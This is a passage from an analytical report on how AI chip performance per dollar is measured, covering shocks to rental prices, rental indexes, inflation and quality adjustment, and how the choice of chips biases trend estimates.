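| Total gain by year 10 | 29-fold | 18-fold | 29-fold | 8.4-fold |

In year 3, the shift and the hump look exactly the same, so no amount of statistics can tell them apart until more data arrive. The lasting shift costs the buyer a fixed delay:

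delay = ln 1.57 / ln 1.40 = 1.3 years

Every later milestone comes 1.3 years late, whether it was due in 2028 or 2038. With a change of slope, the delay keeps growing.

The hump produces the most misleading number in the table, the 120% growth in year 4, when the price only returns to where it would have been anyway. An analyst who started paying attention in year 3 would see performance per dollar more than double in a year and might well credit a new generation of chips.

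### How far one point moves a fitted line

A log-linear fit responds to a shock in its last year by changing the slope, whatever the cause. With n yearly points counted from the middle of the series, the last year is (n − 1)/2 and the squared year numbers add up to n(n² − 1)/12. By the slope formula for a log-linear fit, moving the last logarithm by d changes the slope by

d × [(n − 1)/2] / [n(n² − 1)/12] = 6d / (n(n + 1))

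A 57% price jump lowers the logarithm of performance per dollar by 0.451. For a series that was growing 40% a year, the effect depends heavily on its length:

| Number of yearly points | Change in slope | Fitted growth | Gain projected over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 0 | 40% a year | 29-fold |
| 10 | −0.025 | 37% a year | 23-fold |
| 4 | −0.135 | 22% a year | 7.5-fold |

When a trend is fitted to only four data points, one year of high prices cuts the projected gain by a factor of almost four. If the price increase turns out to be temporary, that whole reduction is an error.

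The first point in a series affects the trend as much as the last, but in the opposite direction. A four-year series that begins in a year when prices are 57% too high gives growth of 60% a year instead of 40%. This matters for AI chips because many recent series start in 2023, including the one behind Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year. SemiAnalysis describes an earlier GPU shortage in 2023 and 2024, when server makers widened their margins and server prices spiked.

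A lasting shift distorts the fit more as it moves toward the middle of the series. If the last m of n points are all lower by the same amount, the slope changes by

6d × m(n − m) / (n(n² − 1))

If performance per dollar grows 40% a year both before and after a 57% price increase, a line fitted to ten points with the increase halfway through gives a growth rate of 31%. The usual remedy is to add a variable that equals 0 before the increase and 1 afterward, which lets the line jump once. But when only one point follows the jump, the new variable absorbs that point completely. The fit then returns the old growth rate, and the analyst has assumed, without testing, that the growth rate did not change.

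### Mining, the pandemic and list prices

GPU prices have spiked before. Cryptocurrency miners, who earn coins by doing large numbers of calculations, bought up gaming GPUs in 2017 and early 2018, and some popular cards sold for nearly twice their list price. Miners returned in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had also raised demand for home computers and disrupted chip supply. Nvidia launched the RTX 3080 gaming card in September 2020 at a list price of $699, and resellers charged more than twice that at the height of the shortage in 2021.

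A series based on list prices misses all of this. Epoch AI's release prices and Del Sozzo and colleagues' launch prices each record one price per chip, on the day it comes out, so they don't reflect a shortage that starts six months later. This is an advantage for a forecaster interested in engineering, but a serious gap for someone trying to work out what buyers could afford in 2021.

List prices can also move in the opposite direction from street prices. Nvidia launched the RTX 4080 in November 2022 at $1,199, after mining demand had collapsed. It had 1.63 times the RTX 3080's listed 32-bit speed. At list prices, performance per dollar fell 5% between the two cards:

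1.63 × 699 / 1,199 = 0.95

A buyer who had faced a street price of $1,400 for the older card saw performance per dollar rise 1.9-fold (1.63 × 1,400 / 1,199). The list-price series began to fall just as the shortage ended.

### Rents from 2023 to 2026

Prices for AI computing mostly fell until late 2025. In the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the midpoint of the price range for a one-year H100 contract fell from about $3.00 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. The composite index, which combines many kinds of rental price, fell from $6.62 to $2.84. By that index, operations per rental dollar on an H100 rose 2.3-fold in about two years, or 53% a year. That is faster than most hardware trends analysts have measured, even though the chip stayed the same.

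The hourly rent for the newer B200 also fell, from about $3.20 in early 2025 to $2.80 later on, according to Financial Times reporting cited in TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the head of the price-data company Silicon Data recalled a widespread belief that the price of compute would "keep going down forever".

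The price of one-year H100 rental contracts rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. SemiAnalysis gives two main causes. Demand rose as people began using AI agents for coding and other long tasks, and as image and video generation grew rapidly. Rising memory prices then made new supply more expensive. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory, LPDDR5 and DDR5, were on track to reach roughly four and five times their year-earlier levels, respectively. To protect their margins, server makers raised prices by much more than the added cost of the parts. Some operators responded by delaying or abandoning new data centers, which left fewer chips to rent as demand grew.

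The memory shock also affected renters of old chips. An H100 installed in 2023 contains memory its owner bought at 2023 prices, but its rent depends on what the next available chip costs and how many customers are waiting. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years before. For those customers, performance per dollar had not grown in that time.

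Short-term B200 rents rose even faster. The investor Tomasz Tunguz noted that the price on an index from Ornn, which runs a trading platform for computing, went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. It peaked at $6.11 on May 30 and then fell back. *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (TechNews 科技新報, 2026) reported that in June, traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted it would reach that level again. But by September 7 it had reached $6.75. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that H100 rents had risen 22% in a month, from $2.69 to $3.28.

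H100 and B200 rental prices both reportedly rose 57% in the year to late November 2026. Ornn's B200 price had nearly tripled in the six months to September, so the size of the shock depends heavily on the index.

There were also signs in November that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, from the same outlet, cites brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out spare servers. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. A cut of that size raises operations per rental dollar by 41%, about as much as a typical year of hardware progress. Parekh adds that new curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips could free up more capacity.

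EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the week to November 28, the B300's implied rent fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, while the B200's rose 4.7% to $9.52 and the H100 and H200 also became more expensive. One week of mixed price changes can't confirm a fall in rents or rule one out. On Ornn's index, the H100's rent had moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within one month that summer.

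### Why rental indexes disagree

SemiAnalysis' two price series diverged in the first months of the shortage. From October 2025 to March 2026, one-year contract prices rose 38%, while the composite index went from $2.84 to $2.80. This is probably largely because providers rarely change their prices for on-demand capacity, which customers can rent without a contract. When demand rises, providers sell out before they raise prices, and SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February. An index that relies on posted prices can therefore stay flat while the chips become impossible to rent.

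Advertised prices can also be well above what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) cautions against comparing the two directly, because they cover different providers and dates and the index gives more weight to large rentals. A price series that switched from the index to the advertised median would show a 29% rise even if neither had changed.

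In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' composite for the B200 was $3.68, while Ornn's index reached $4.95. Around the start of December, four indexes reportedly ranged from $6.62 to $8.92. In both cases the highest figure is about 35% above the lowest, a gap equal to almost 11 months of growth at 40% a year.

S&P Global's Platts division, best known for oil and gas prices, began another attempt at a standard price on December 1, when it launched daily assessments of GPU rental prices. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) lists 16 of them. They cover on-demand and interruptible service for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, with separate assessments in dollars per GPU-hour and dollars per million output tokens.

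Prices per GPU-hour and per token could easily show different trends. If GPU rents rise 57% while better software doubles the number of tokens a GPU produces in an hour, the price per token falls 21%. A per-token series therefore combines the effects of scarcity and software progress, and shouldn't go into a forecast that counts better algorithms separately.

Contract length makes a bigger difference than the choice of index. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what customers pay for a megawatt of AI capacity for a year. These figures are easier to compare with hourly rents when converted to a price per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300 GPUs, so each megawatt supports about 480 GPUs, or 4.2 million GPU-hours a year.

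| Contract | Dollars per megawatt per year | Approximate dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | $40 million | $9.50 |
| IREN, three years | over $20 million | over $4.80 |
| Nvidia from IREN, five years | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.30–4.40 |
| Nscale average, five years | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
| Microsoft from IREN, five years | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

The conversion is rough, since the contracts cover different chips and services and some date from before the shortage. Still, the short-term figure is very close to the late-November B200 price, and a customer with a five-year contract pays between a quarter and half of that. The leading AI developers rent much of their capacity on long contracts, so dividing their whole budgets by the spot price would greatly underestimate how much computing they have. The spot price is the right one for a startup that needs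 a few hundred GPUs next month.

### A forward curve that missed

If future rental prices could be predicted from the market, a forecaster would know whether to treat the 2026 rise as temporary. In April 2026, Silicon Data launched the GPU Forward Curve, which seemed to offer such a prediction. SiliconANGLE (2026) described it as representing the industry's "collective expectation" of future on-demand prices.

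CFA UK, a professional body for investment analysts, defines the terms more carefully. The spot rate is the price of renting a GPU today, and the term rate is what customers pay today to secure one for a set period. The forward rate is the future price that the term rates imply. For example, if a one-year contract costs $2.40 an hour and a two-year contract costs $2.20, then, ignoring interest, the implied price for the second year is

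2 × 2.20 − 2.40 = $2.00

This calculation holds even if nobody believes that rents will be $2.00 next year. Providers prefer long contracts, partly because they can borrow against the guaranteed income, so they may accept a lower rate for them. The curve then slopes downward even if everyone expects prices to stay level. It can also slope upward. SiliconANGLE notes that some companies were paying more than the current on-demand rate to lock in future access.

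B200 rents reportedly ended up 84% above what the curve had implied. A forecaster who relied on the curve would have expected 1.84 times as many operations per rental dollar as buyers actually got, an error equal to 1.8 years of growth at 40%. The Kalshi traders were wrong in the same direction, as were the many people in 2025 who expected H100 rents to drop as Blackwell chips arrived. These misses suggest that neither a falling nor a rising curve is good evidence about whether a shock will last, though they don't mean that market forecasts will always be too low.

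### Operations per rental dollar

For a rented chip, the peak number of operations that a dollar buys is

operations per rental dollar = peak FLOP/s × 3,600 / hourly rent

A given chip's speed is constant, so its compute per dollar changes only with rent. The 57% rise in rent reported for the year to November 2026 cuts compute per dollar by 36% for both the H100 and the B200, since 1 / 1.57 = 0.64. The table uses dense 16-bit speeds and compares prices only within the same index.

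| Chip and price series | Period | Change in rent | Peak operations per dollar, in units of 10^18 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 | 2.10 to 1.52 | −28% |
| B200, Ornn | March to September 2026 | $2.31 to $6.75 | 3.43 to 1.17 | −66% |
| H100 and B200, reported annual rise | November 2025 to November 2026 | +57% | – | −36% |

Scarcity also shrank the gain from moving to a newer chip. The B200 has 2.2 times the 16-bit speed of the H200, and in early March it cost only 14% more to rent on Ornn's index, so it gave almost twice as many operations per dollar. By September it cost 48% more, and its advantage had fallen to 1.5-fold. Compared with the H100, the advantage was a mere 8%. Renters were paying for speed almost in proportion, which left little of Nvidia's engineering progress for them to keep. (A renter who could use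 the B200's 4-bit arithmetic still did considerably better.)

### Whether scarcity belongs in the trend

The higher price is a real cost for anyone who has to rent computing. A research group with a fixed budget could run 36% less training in November 2026 than a year earlier, even though chip designs had improved. Companies that own their chips also bear this cost, though less visibly, because they could have sold the hours they spend on their own experiments, and those hours were worth more in 2026.

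But the price is a poor measure of the technology. The H100 became cheaper to rent for two years and then more expensive, though the chip itself did not change. Short-term rents also seem to be far above the cost of supplying the chips. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that building a megawatt of capacity costs $8.6–11.4 million a year when spread over five years. Operating it adds about $0.9 million a year, based on Epoch AI's data center figures, which brings the total to at most $12.3 million before financing. Short-term customers pay more than three times as much.

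Demand explains much of that gap. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep older GPUs useful because the models are cheap to run on rented chips. It estimates a cost of $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens at full utilization. Ornn sells data on this market and has an interest in its growth, but the H100's rising rent fits the argument, since the rent should have fallen if newer chips had simply made the H100 obsolete.

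Increases in memory prices are harder to classify. They raise the cost of building a server, so they are more than a markup by the chip's owner. But a fivefold rise within a year reflects a shortage of factories rather than a lost ability to make memory, and new factories can reverse it.

A forecast for the next year or two should therefore use the prices buyers will pay, with separate figures for spot customers and those on long contracts. A forecast for the 2030s is better off taking its growth rate from a longer, cost-based series and treating the shortage as a shift in level that may later disappear. If short-term rents fell to the cost of supply, operations per rental dollar would rise more than threefold, a one-time gain like the one from a cut in Nvidia's margin.

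Chip rental prices rose partly because AI companies spent more. When the supply of chips is fixed, a 57% increase in budgets can raise the price by 57% and buy no additional computing. A forecaster who multiplies 2026 budgets by 2025 operations per dollar counts the extra money but not its effect on prices, and will overestimate training compute.

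## Adjusting for inflation and for quality

The 57% rise in chip rents made computing more expensive relative to other things a company could buy, whereas general inflation changes the value of the dollar itself. Analysts often correct for inflation by restating old prices in the dollars of a single year. Economists who compile price indexes also try to hold product quality constant. Correcting for inflation usually changes a hardware trend by a few percentage points a year, while correcting for quality has changed one trend by more than sixty points a year.

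### Nominal and real dollars

A nominal price is the number of dollars a buyer paid at the time. A real price restates that amount in the dollars of a chosen base year:

real price = nominal price × (price level in the base year / price level at purchase)

Suppose a chip from 2015 and a chip from 2025 both cost $1,000, the newer one is twice as fast, and general prices rose 30% in between. In nominal dollars, performance per dollar doubled. In 2025 dollars, the older chip cost $1,300, so performance per dollar rose 2.6-fold. Adjusting for inflation makes wage growth look slower, but it makes hardware progress look faster because dollars are in the denominator, so raising old prices lowers old performance per dollar.

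For annual rates, the conversion is

(1 + real growth) = (1 + nominal growth) × (1 + inflation)

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars. In nominal dollars, the figure is 45%. The two rates imply inflation of 2.8% a year, since 1.49 / 1.45 = 1.028.

Del Sozzo and colleagues use nominal dollars so that their results can be compared with price studies by statistical agencies and academics. They also point out that readers can easily apply whichever inflation measure they prefer. US consumer prices rose about 2.5% a year between 2007 and 2025, so the 40.8% annual growth they report in 16-bit speed per dollar is about 44% in real terms. Inflation therefore accounts for more than a third of the apparent gap between 40.8% and Epoch AI's 49%.

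Steady inflation changes only a trend's slope, but a burst of inflation bends the trend. US consumer prices rose 4.7% in 2021, 8.0% in 2022 and 4.1% in 2023. The table shows how inflation in those years affects a nominal series if real growth is steady, and a real series if nominal growth is steady.

| Year | Inflation | Nominal growth, if real growth is always 40% | Real growth, if nominal growth is always 37% |
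|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.2% | 38% | 39% |
| 2021 | 4.7% | 34% | 43% |
| 2022 | 8.0% | 30% | 48% |
| 2023 | 4.1% | 34% | 43% |
| 2024 | 2.9% | 36% | 41% |

An analyst who looked only at nominal prices from 2022 to 2024 would see growth in performance per dollar rise from 30% to 36% and might call it an acceleration. Compared with steady 2% inflation, inflation over those three years leaves nominal performance per dollar only about 10% lower, a delay of less than four months at 40% growth.

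### Which price index to use

A consumer price index (CPI) measures the prices households pay. The GDP deflator covers everything a country produces, including machinery and government services. A producer price index (PPI) measures the prices sellers receive, often for one industry. The CPI and the GDP deflator usually differ by a few tenths of a percentage point a year, so switching between them barely changes a chip trend.

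Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the CPI to express prices in 2024 dollars. According to its notes, no comprehensive price index exists for AI goods and services. The CPI can't show how much AI equipment a sum of money bought, but it does reflect what else the money could have bought (the opportunity cost).

A price index for chips might seem more relevant, but it removes the trend that the analyst wants to measure. If performance per dollar grows 40% a year, the price of a fixed amount of performance falls 29% a year. Using that fall as the "inflation" rate gives

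1.40 × 0.71 = 1.00

or no growth at all. All the progress is in the index. A chip price index is the right tool for a different job, which is turning spending into a quantity. If spending on chips doubles while the price of a fixed amount of performance halves, buyers get four times as much performance.

A forecast must state spending and operations per dollar either both in nominal dollars or both in real dollars. A forecaster who multiplies nominal budgets by a real trend in operations per dollar counts inflation as extra computing. At 2.8% annual inflation, this overstates compute by 32% after ten years.

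### Computing costs since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) measured the cost of computing from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006, using data on 253 devices. One unit of computing power is roughly the ability to add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. For early machines, Nordhaus used the time they took to add. For computers from the 1940s to the 1970s, he also included memory and the length of the numbers they handled, and for modern ones he used results from standard test programs.

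Joining such different measures could cause large errors, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. A colleague ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell computer. By that test the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion in the joined series.

To calculate cost, Nordhaus spread each machine's price over its use and added operating costs. He assumed a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. He converted the result to real dollars with the GDP price index, or to hours of labor by dividing it by the hourly wage. He reports logarithmic growth rates, which the table converts to ordinary annual rates.

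| 1850 to 2006 | Improvement | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.05 trillion-fold | 20% |
| Computing per real dollar | 7.1 trillion-fold | 21% |
| Computing per hour of labor | 73 trillion-fold | 23% |

A million computations took 278 hours by hand, but in the early 2000s they cost as much as about 30 billionths of a second of a worker's time.

The labor measure improved ten times as much as the dollar measure because real wages rose tenfold. Nordhaus gives two reasons for using wages. First, the price of computing relative to wages matters to a business that can substitute machines for clerks. Second, a general price index includes computers, so cheaper computing lowers the index it is measured against.

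Averages over 156 years do not show the sharp break around 1944. Computing per real dollar grew slowly before then, by 45% a year from 1945 to 1980, and by 90% a year after 1980.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended this approach to 2022. It covers central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most computers, and GPUs, with prices adjusted by the GDP deflator. Its rates are base-10 logarithms written as percentages, which makes them easy to misread. A GPU cost decline of "8%" a year means performance per dollar grew 21% a year (10^0.081 = 1.21).

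| Growth in performance per real dollar | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, average of four tests | 57% | 23% | 3% |
| GPUs, 32-bit speed | – | 39% (from 2006) | 21% |

The 3% figure depends heavily on one test in which the cost of computing rose. The other three tests average about 9%. The GPU figures leave out the gain from narrower number formats, so the slowdown after 2015 doesn't describe what AI developers experienced.

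### How a price index holds quality constant

Statistical agencies try to measure how much the price of the same product has changed, which is hard when last year's product is no longer sold. A matched-model index compares only models on sale in both periods and averages their price changes. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality, then measures how much prices changed for a given level of quality.

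The two methods can give very different results. For example, a chipmaker might sell two chip models in the first year and add two better ones in the second, without cutting the prices of the original two.

| Chip | Performance | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $200 | $200 |
| B | 200 | $400 | $400 |
| C | 200 | – | $200 |
| D | 400 | – | $400 |

Only A and B are on sale in both years, and their prices haven't changed. The matched-model index therefore stays the same, although $200 now buys twice as much performance.

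A hedonic index fits the equation

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 in year 2, 0 in year 1)

Here b measures how strongly price rises with performance, and d is the change in the logarithm of price after allowing for performance. The best fit to only each year's new chips (A and B, then C and D) has b = 1 and d = −0.69. The quality-adjusted price change is e^−0.69 − 1, a fall of 50%.

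Including all six prices gives a best fit of b = 0.6 and d = −0.21, a fall of only 19%. The old chips pull the estimate toward zero, even though few buyers would pay $400 for B when C has the same performance for $200. If the company had cut A to $100 and B to $200, all three methods would show a 50% fall.

Performance per dollar is a special case of the hedonic method in which the analyst sets b to 1 instead of estimating it, so a chip with twice the performance counts as worth twice as much. This is reasonable for work that buyers can divide among many chips, but less so when they will pay a large premium for one fast chip.

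### The dispute over microprocessor prices

According to the official US producer price index, microprocessor prices fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue that most of this slowdown is a measurement error.

Their explanation starts with a change in list pricing at Intel, the dominant maker. Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year, but did so for only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. The official index tracks the price of each model over time, so once these cuts became rare, it stopped registering much of the improvement that came with new chips, as in the example above. Outsiders can't tell whether Intel kept its old prices or gave large customers secret discounts, but Byrne and colleagues think either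 practice would bias the index.

They estimated hedonic indexes for Intel's desktop chips in two ways. One controls for scores on SPEC, a widely used set of test programs. The other controls for technical features such as clock speed, core count and cache size. They prefer to use only prices from each chip's first year, because older list prices no longer reflect market prices.

| Price change per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
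|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, test scores, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, test scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical features, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

Their preferred index shows no slowdown in the rapid decline. They reject the feature-based version because it implies that chip quality barely improved after 2004. That version closely follows clock speed, which stopped rising around then because of heat, but Intel continued to raise performance by adding cores and improving their design.

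*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2020) reaches the opposite conclusion. Flamm built a separate hedonic index from detailed chip features, using both Intel's list prices and retail prices, and found that the decline in prices had slowed markedly. Price declines also slowed for memory chips and for chips from contract manufacturers. Flamm thinks the steady 42% decline is probably an artifact of variables missing from the regression. A chip's price depends on both its production cost and its performance, so the regression needs the features that affect cost even if a test score measures performance perfectly.

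Manufacturing data also support Flamm. At Intel, the area of each transistor shrank by an average of 38% per generation between the 130-nanometer and 22-nanometer processes, less than the traditional 50%. If the cost of processing silicon stayed constant and a generation took two years, cost per transistor would fall 21% a year instead of 29%. For quality-adjusted prices to fall 42% a year, better design or lower profit margins would have to contribute a large additional decline.

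Byrne and colleagues' own robustness check also leaves some doubt. When they put the test scores and the features into one regression, performance had a positive and statistically significant effect on price in slightly less than half of the cases. The features and scores could simply overlap too much to separate, but the result doesn't rule out Flamm's objection.

A plain ratio avoids the regression altogether. Byrne and colleagues report that test scores for new desktop chips rose 41% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. The average price of a new chip fell 11% a year over the whole period. Performance per dollar therefore grew roughly

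1.41 / 0.89 = 1.58, or 58% a year, before 2004

1.29 / 0.89 = 1.45, or 45% a year, afterward

These figures are rough because the later scores come from a test that gives more credit for multiple cores. Coyle and Hampton found a larger slowdown, from 57% to 23%, in a sample made up mostly of servers. The preferred hedonic index shows faster progress partly because its estimates of b are between 2 and 3 after 2006, so it weights performance gains two to three times as heavily as a plain ratio does.

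The official index almost certainly understated progress, since even the feature-based index fell more than twice as fast from 2009 to 2013. Progress probably did slow after the mid-2000s, but by much less than the official figures suggest.

### A 24% yearly fall in GPU prices

More recently, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that the price of a trillion FLOP/s on GPUs fell 24% a year for 17 years. They compared two Nvidia gaming cards at nominal prices. The GeForce 8800 GT cost $349 in 2007 and delivered 0.3 trillion FLOP/s, while the RTX 4060 cost $299 in 2024 and delivered 15.1 trillion. They also plotted a larger set of Nvidia and AMD cards and regarded the pair as representative.

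The 24% is a logarithmic rate. The price of a trillion FLOP/s fell from $1,163 to about $20, and

ln(1,163 / 20) / 17 = 0.24

As an ordinary annual rate, this is a fall of 21%, or growth of 27% in performance per dollar. Treating the 24% as an ordinary decline would give growth of 32% (1 / 0.76).

Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this estimate combines gaming, laptop, workstation and data center products. It also uses 32-bit speeds from ordinary cores, which leaves out tensor cores. The data center GPUs they studied became 51% faster a year at 32 bits, compared with 23% for the cards in the other study. Prices for these data center GPUs rose 14.8% a year, compared with a 1% annual fall in the other study.

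Those differences mostly cancel out in the ratio. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 32-bit speed per dollar grew 31% a year, only four percentage points above the 27% implied by the two gaming cards. The number format makes a larger difference, since their 16-bit rate is 41%. Baily and colleagues say that FLOP/s probably understates progress in AI hardware, partly because of tensor cores. Their estimate is reasonable for general 32-bit computing, but too low for a forecast of AI training.

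### Inflation compared with quality

In these examples, adjusting for inflation changes the forecast much less than adjusting for quality does. The last column of the table shows how far apart two forecasts would be after ten years if each growth rate continued.

| Change of method | Growth per dollar or per hour of labor | Difference after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal to real dollars, AI chips | 45% to 49% | 1.3-fold |
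| Real dollars to hours of labor, 1850–2006 | 21% to 23% | 1.2-fold |
| Feature-based to score-based index, microprocessors, 2009–2013 | 16% to 72% | 51-fold |
| Official to score-based index, microprocessors, 2009–2013 | 6% to 72% | 125-fold |

The microprocessor rows are an extreme case, and the 72% rate is disputed. But even using the plain ratio of 45% a year instead of the official 6% gives a 22-fold difference after ten years.

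Most AI forecasts avoid the largest of these errors because they divide a chip's measured speed by its price instead of using an official chip index. They still miss improvements that don't appear in peak speed. For example, the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. If that memory adds $4,000 to the H100's $26,000 price, FLOP/s per dollar falls 13%, even though many buyers would find the H200 the better value. A hedonic index that included memory could account for this improvement, but it would need reliable transaction prices for many chips, which are hard to find.

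## Which chips and which years are counted

A hardware trend also depends on which chips an analyst includes and when the series begins. In 2022, Epoch AI calculated three growth rates for price-performance from one collection of GPUs. Forecasts based on the fastest and slowest rates would differ by a factor of 2.7 after ten years.

### Three trends from 470 GPUs

Epoch AI merged two older lists into a set of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021, and divided each GPU's 32-bit speed by its price. It fitted one trend line to all 470, another to the 26 models that machine learning researchers commonly used, and a third to the 57 models that offered the most performance per dollar in a given month.

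| GPUs | Doubling time in years | 95% confidence interval | Growth per year | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 | 33% | 17 |
| Used in machine learning | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 | 40% | 28 |
| Best of each month | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 | 26% | 10 |

The machine learning trend is the obvious choice for an AI forecast but also the least certain. The interval for its doubling time corresponds to a gain of between 9-fold and 90-fold over ten years, and it includes the whole group's doubling time of 2.46 years.

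Epoch AI also suspected that this trend partly reflected the choices of buyers. The older GPUs in machine learning papers were middling value for their time, while the later ones were among the best. Laboratories with growing budgets may simply have moved up the range. On a logarithmic scale, the trend for the chips in use is the trend for the whole market plus the users' movement within it:

0.335 = 0.282 + 0.053

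The last term contributes about 5% a year, but only until laboratories are buying the best chips on sale. Epoch AI therefore considered 2.5 years a better estimate of hardware progress than 2 years.

The price-performance chart from Our World in Data has a similar problem. It includes a GPU only if developers used it to train a major AI model (one with over a billion parameters) or if its maker designed it for machine learning. The first condition depends on which chips laboratories later chose to buy.

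Epoch AI describes the slower growth of each month's best GPUs as statistically significant, but the result is borderline because the intervals overlap between 2.54 and 2.72 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found slower per-dollar growth among the best GPUs, although they defined "best" as fastest rather than best value.

Epoch AI dropped GPUs from before 2006 because they predate general-purpose computing on graphics chips, so their speeds may not be comparable with those of later GPUs. It also couldn't check those speeds, since most datasheets from that time don't list FLOP/s. Epoch AI also left out GPUs with no known price, so it looked separately at 1,848 GPUs with a known speed, with or without a price. Speed grew at almost the same rate in that larger group.

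### Earlier estimates from records

Two earlier studies of GPU prices reached very different results. Epoch AI quotes a doubling time of 1.5 years from the research organization Median Group (2018). It also quotes three doubling times from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI: 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 for 16-bit and 1.8 for 16-bit fused multiply-adds, the combined operation that tensor cores perform. The original AI Impacts page, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), gives slightly different estimates. It reports that prices fall tenfold in 17, 10 and 5 years, which means doubling times of 5.1, 3.0 and 1.5 years.

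Median Group, Epoch AI and AI Impacts all divide 32-bit arithmetic speed by a price in dollars. Over ten years, that ratio would grow 100-fold by Median Group's estimate, 17-fold by Epoch AI's and about 4-fold by AI Impacts'.

Median Group used 223 GPUs, some from before 2006. Epoch AI later found problems in the group's estimates, which the group corrected. The fit weighted each GPU by the square root of its performance per dollar, which gave later chips more weight. A GPU with 100 times the performance per dollar of another counted ten times as much.

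For its release-price series, AI Impacts took the lowest price per FLOP/s in each ten-day period and fitted a line to those minimums. It did much the same for its preferred series, which used 38,138 shop prices, but first removed the cheapest 5% in each period to exclude brief offers on a few cards. For 32-bit arithmetic, the release prices implied a tenfold fall in 12.5 years, and the shop prices implied one in 17 years. Part of that gap came from the starting date, because release prices from 2011 onward implied 13.5 years.

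The fastest of these trends, for fused multiply-adds, covers only about five years and, by Epoch AI's count, is based on nine data points. Tensor cores arrived in the middle of that period and improved the best value by about half an order of magnitude, or threefold. A jump of that size is nearly half of the growth measured over the five years.

Records can also improve because a dataset gets bigger. Suppose the value of GPUs released in the same year varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural logarithmic scale. On average, the best of five GPUs is then 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above it. If an analyst found five GPUs for the first year and 50 for the tenth, the record would rise

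e^(0.5 × (2.25 − 1.16)) = 1.7-fold

with no progress at all, which adds more than 5% a year to the trend. AI Impacts saw a steep fall in price before late 2007, attributed it to a lack of early data, and left it out.

### A century of record machines

The best-known chart of this kind is by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. It plots calculations per second per $1,000 from about 1900, starting with mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. The line bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil concluded that the doubling time fell from three years in the first half of the 20th century to one year by its end.

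Each point is one notable machine, and the chart contains a few dozen of them. The type of machine keeps changing, from tabulators to mainframes to personal computers, as each new type becomes the best value. A line that moves to the best type will bend upward even if no type ever accelerates. For example, suppose one kind of computer gives 100 units of performance per dollar and improves 20% a year, while another gives 10 units and improves 60% a year. The second kind catches up after

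ln(100 / 10) / (ln 1.60 − ln 1.20) = 8 years

The best available value grows 20% a year until then and 60% afterward. Buyers who can switch do get this gain, but growth will speed up again only if a third kind of computer appears that improves even faster.

Selection can't explain the whole bend, because Nordhaus also found faster growth after 1945 and again after 1980 in a much broader set of devices. But Kurzweil's one-year doubling failed as a forecast for GPUs. It implies a roughly 33,000-fold gain over the 15 years to 2021, but the 470 GPUs improved about 70-fold, not counting any one-time gain from moving to GPUs.

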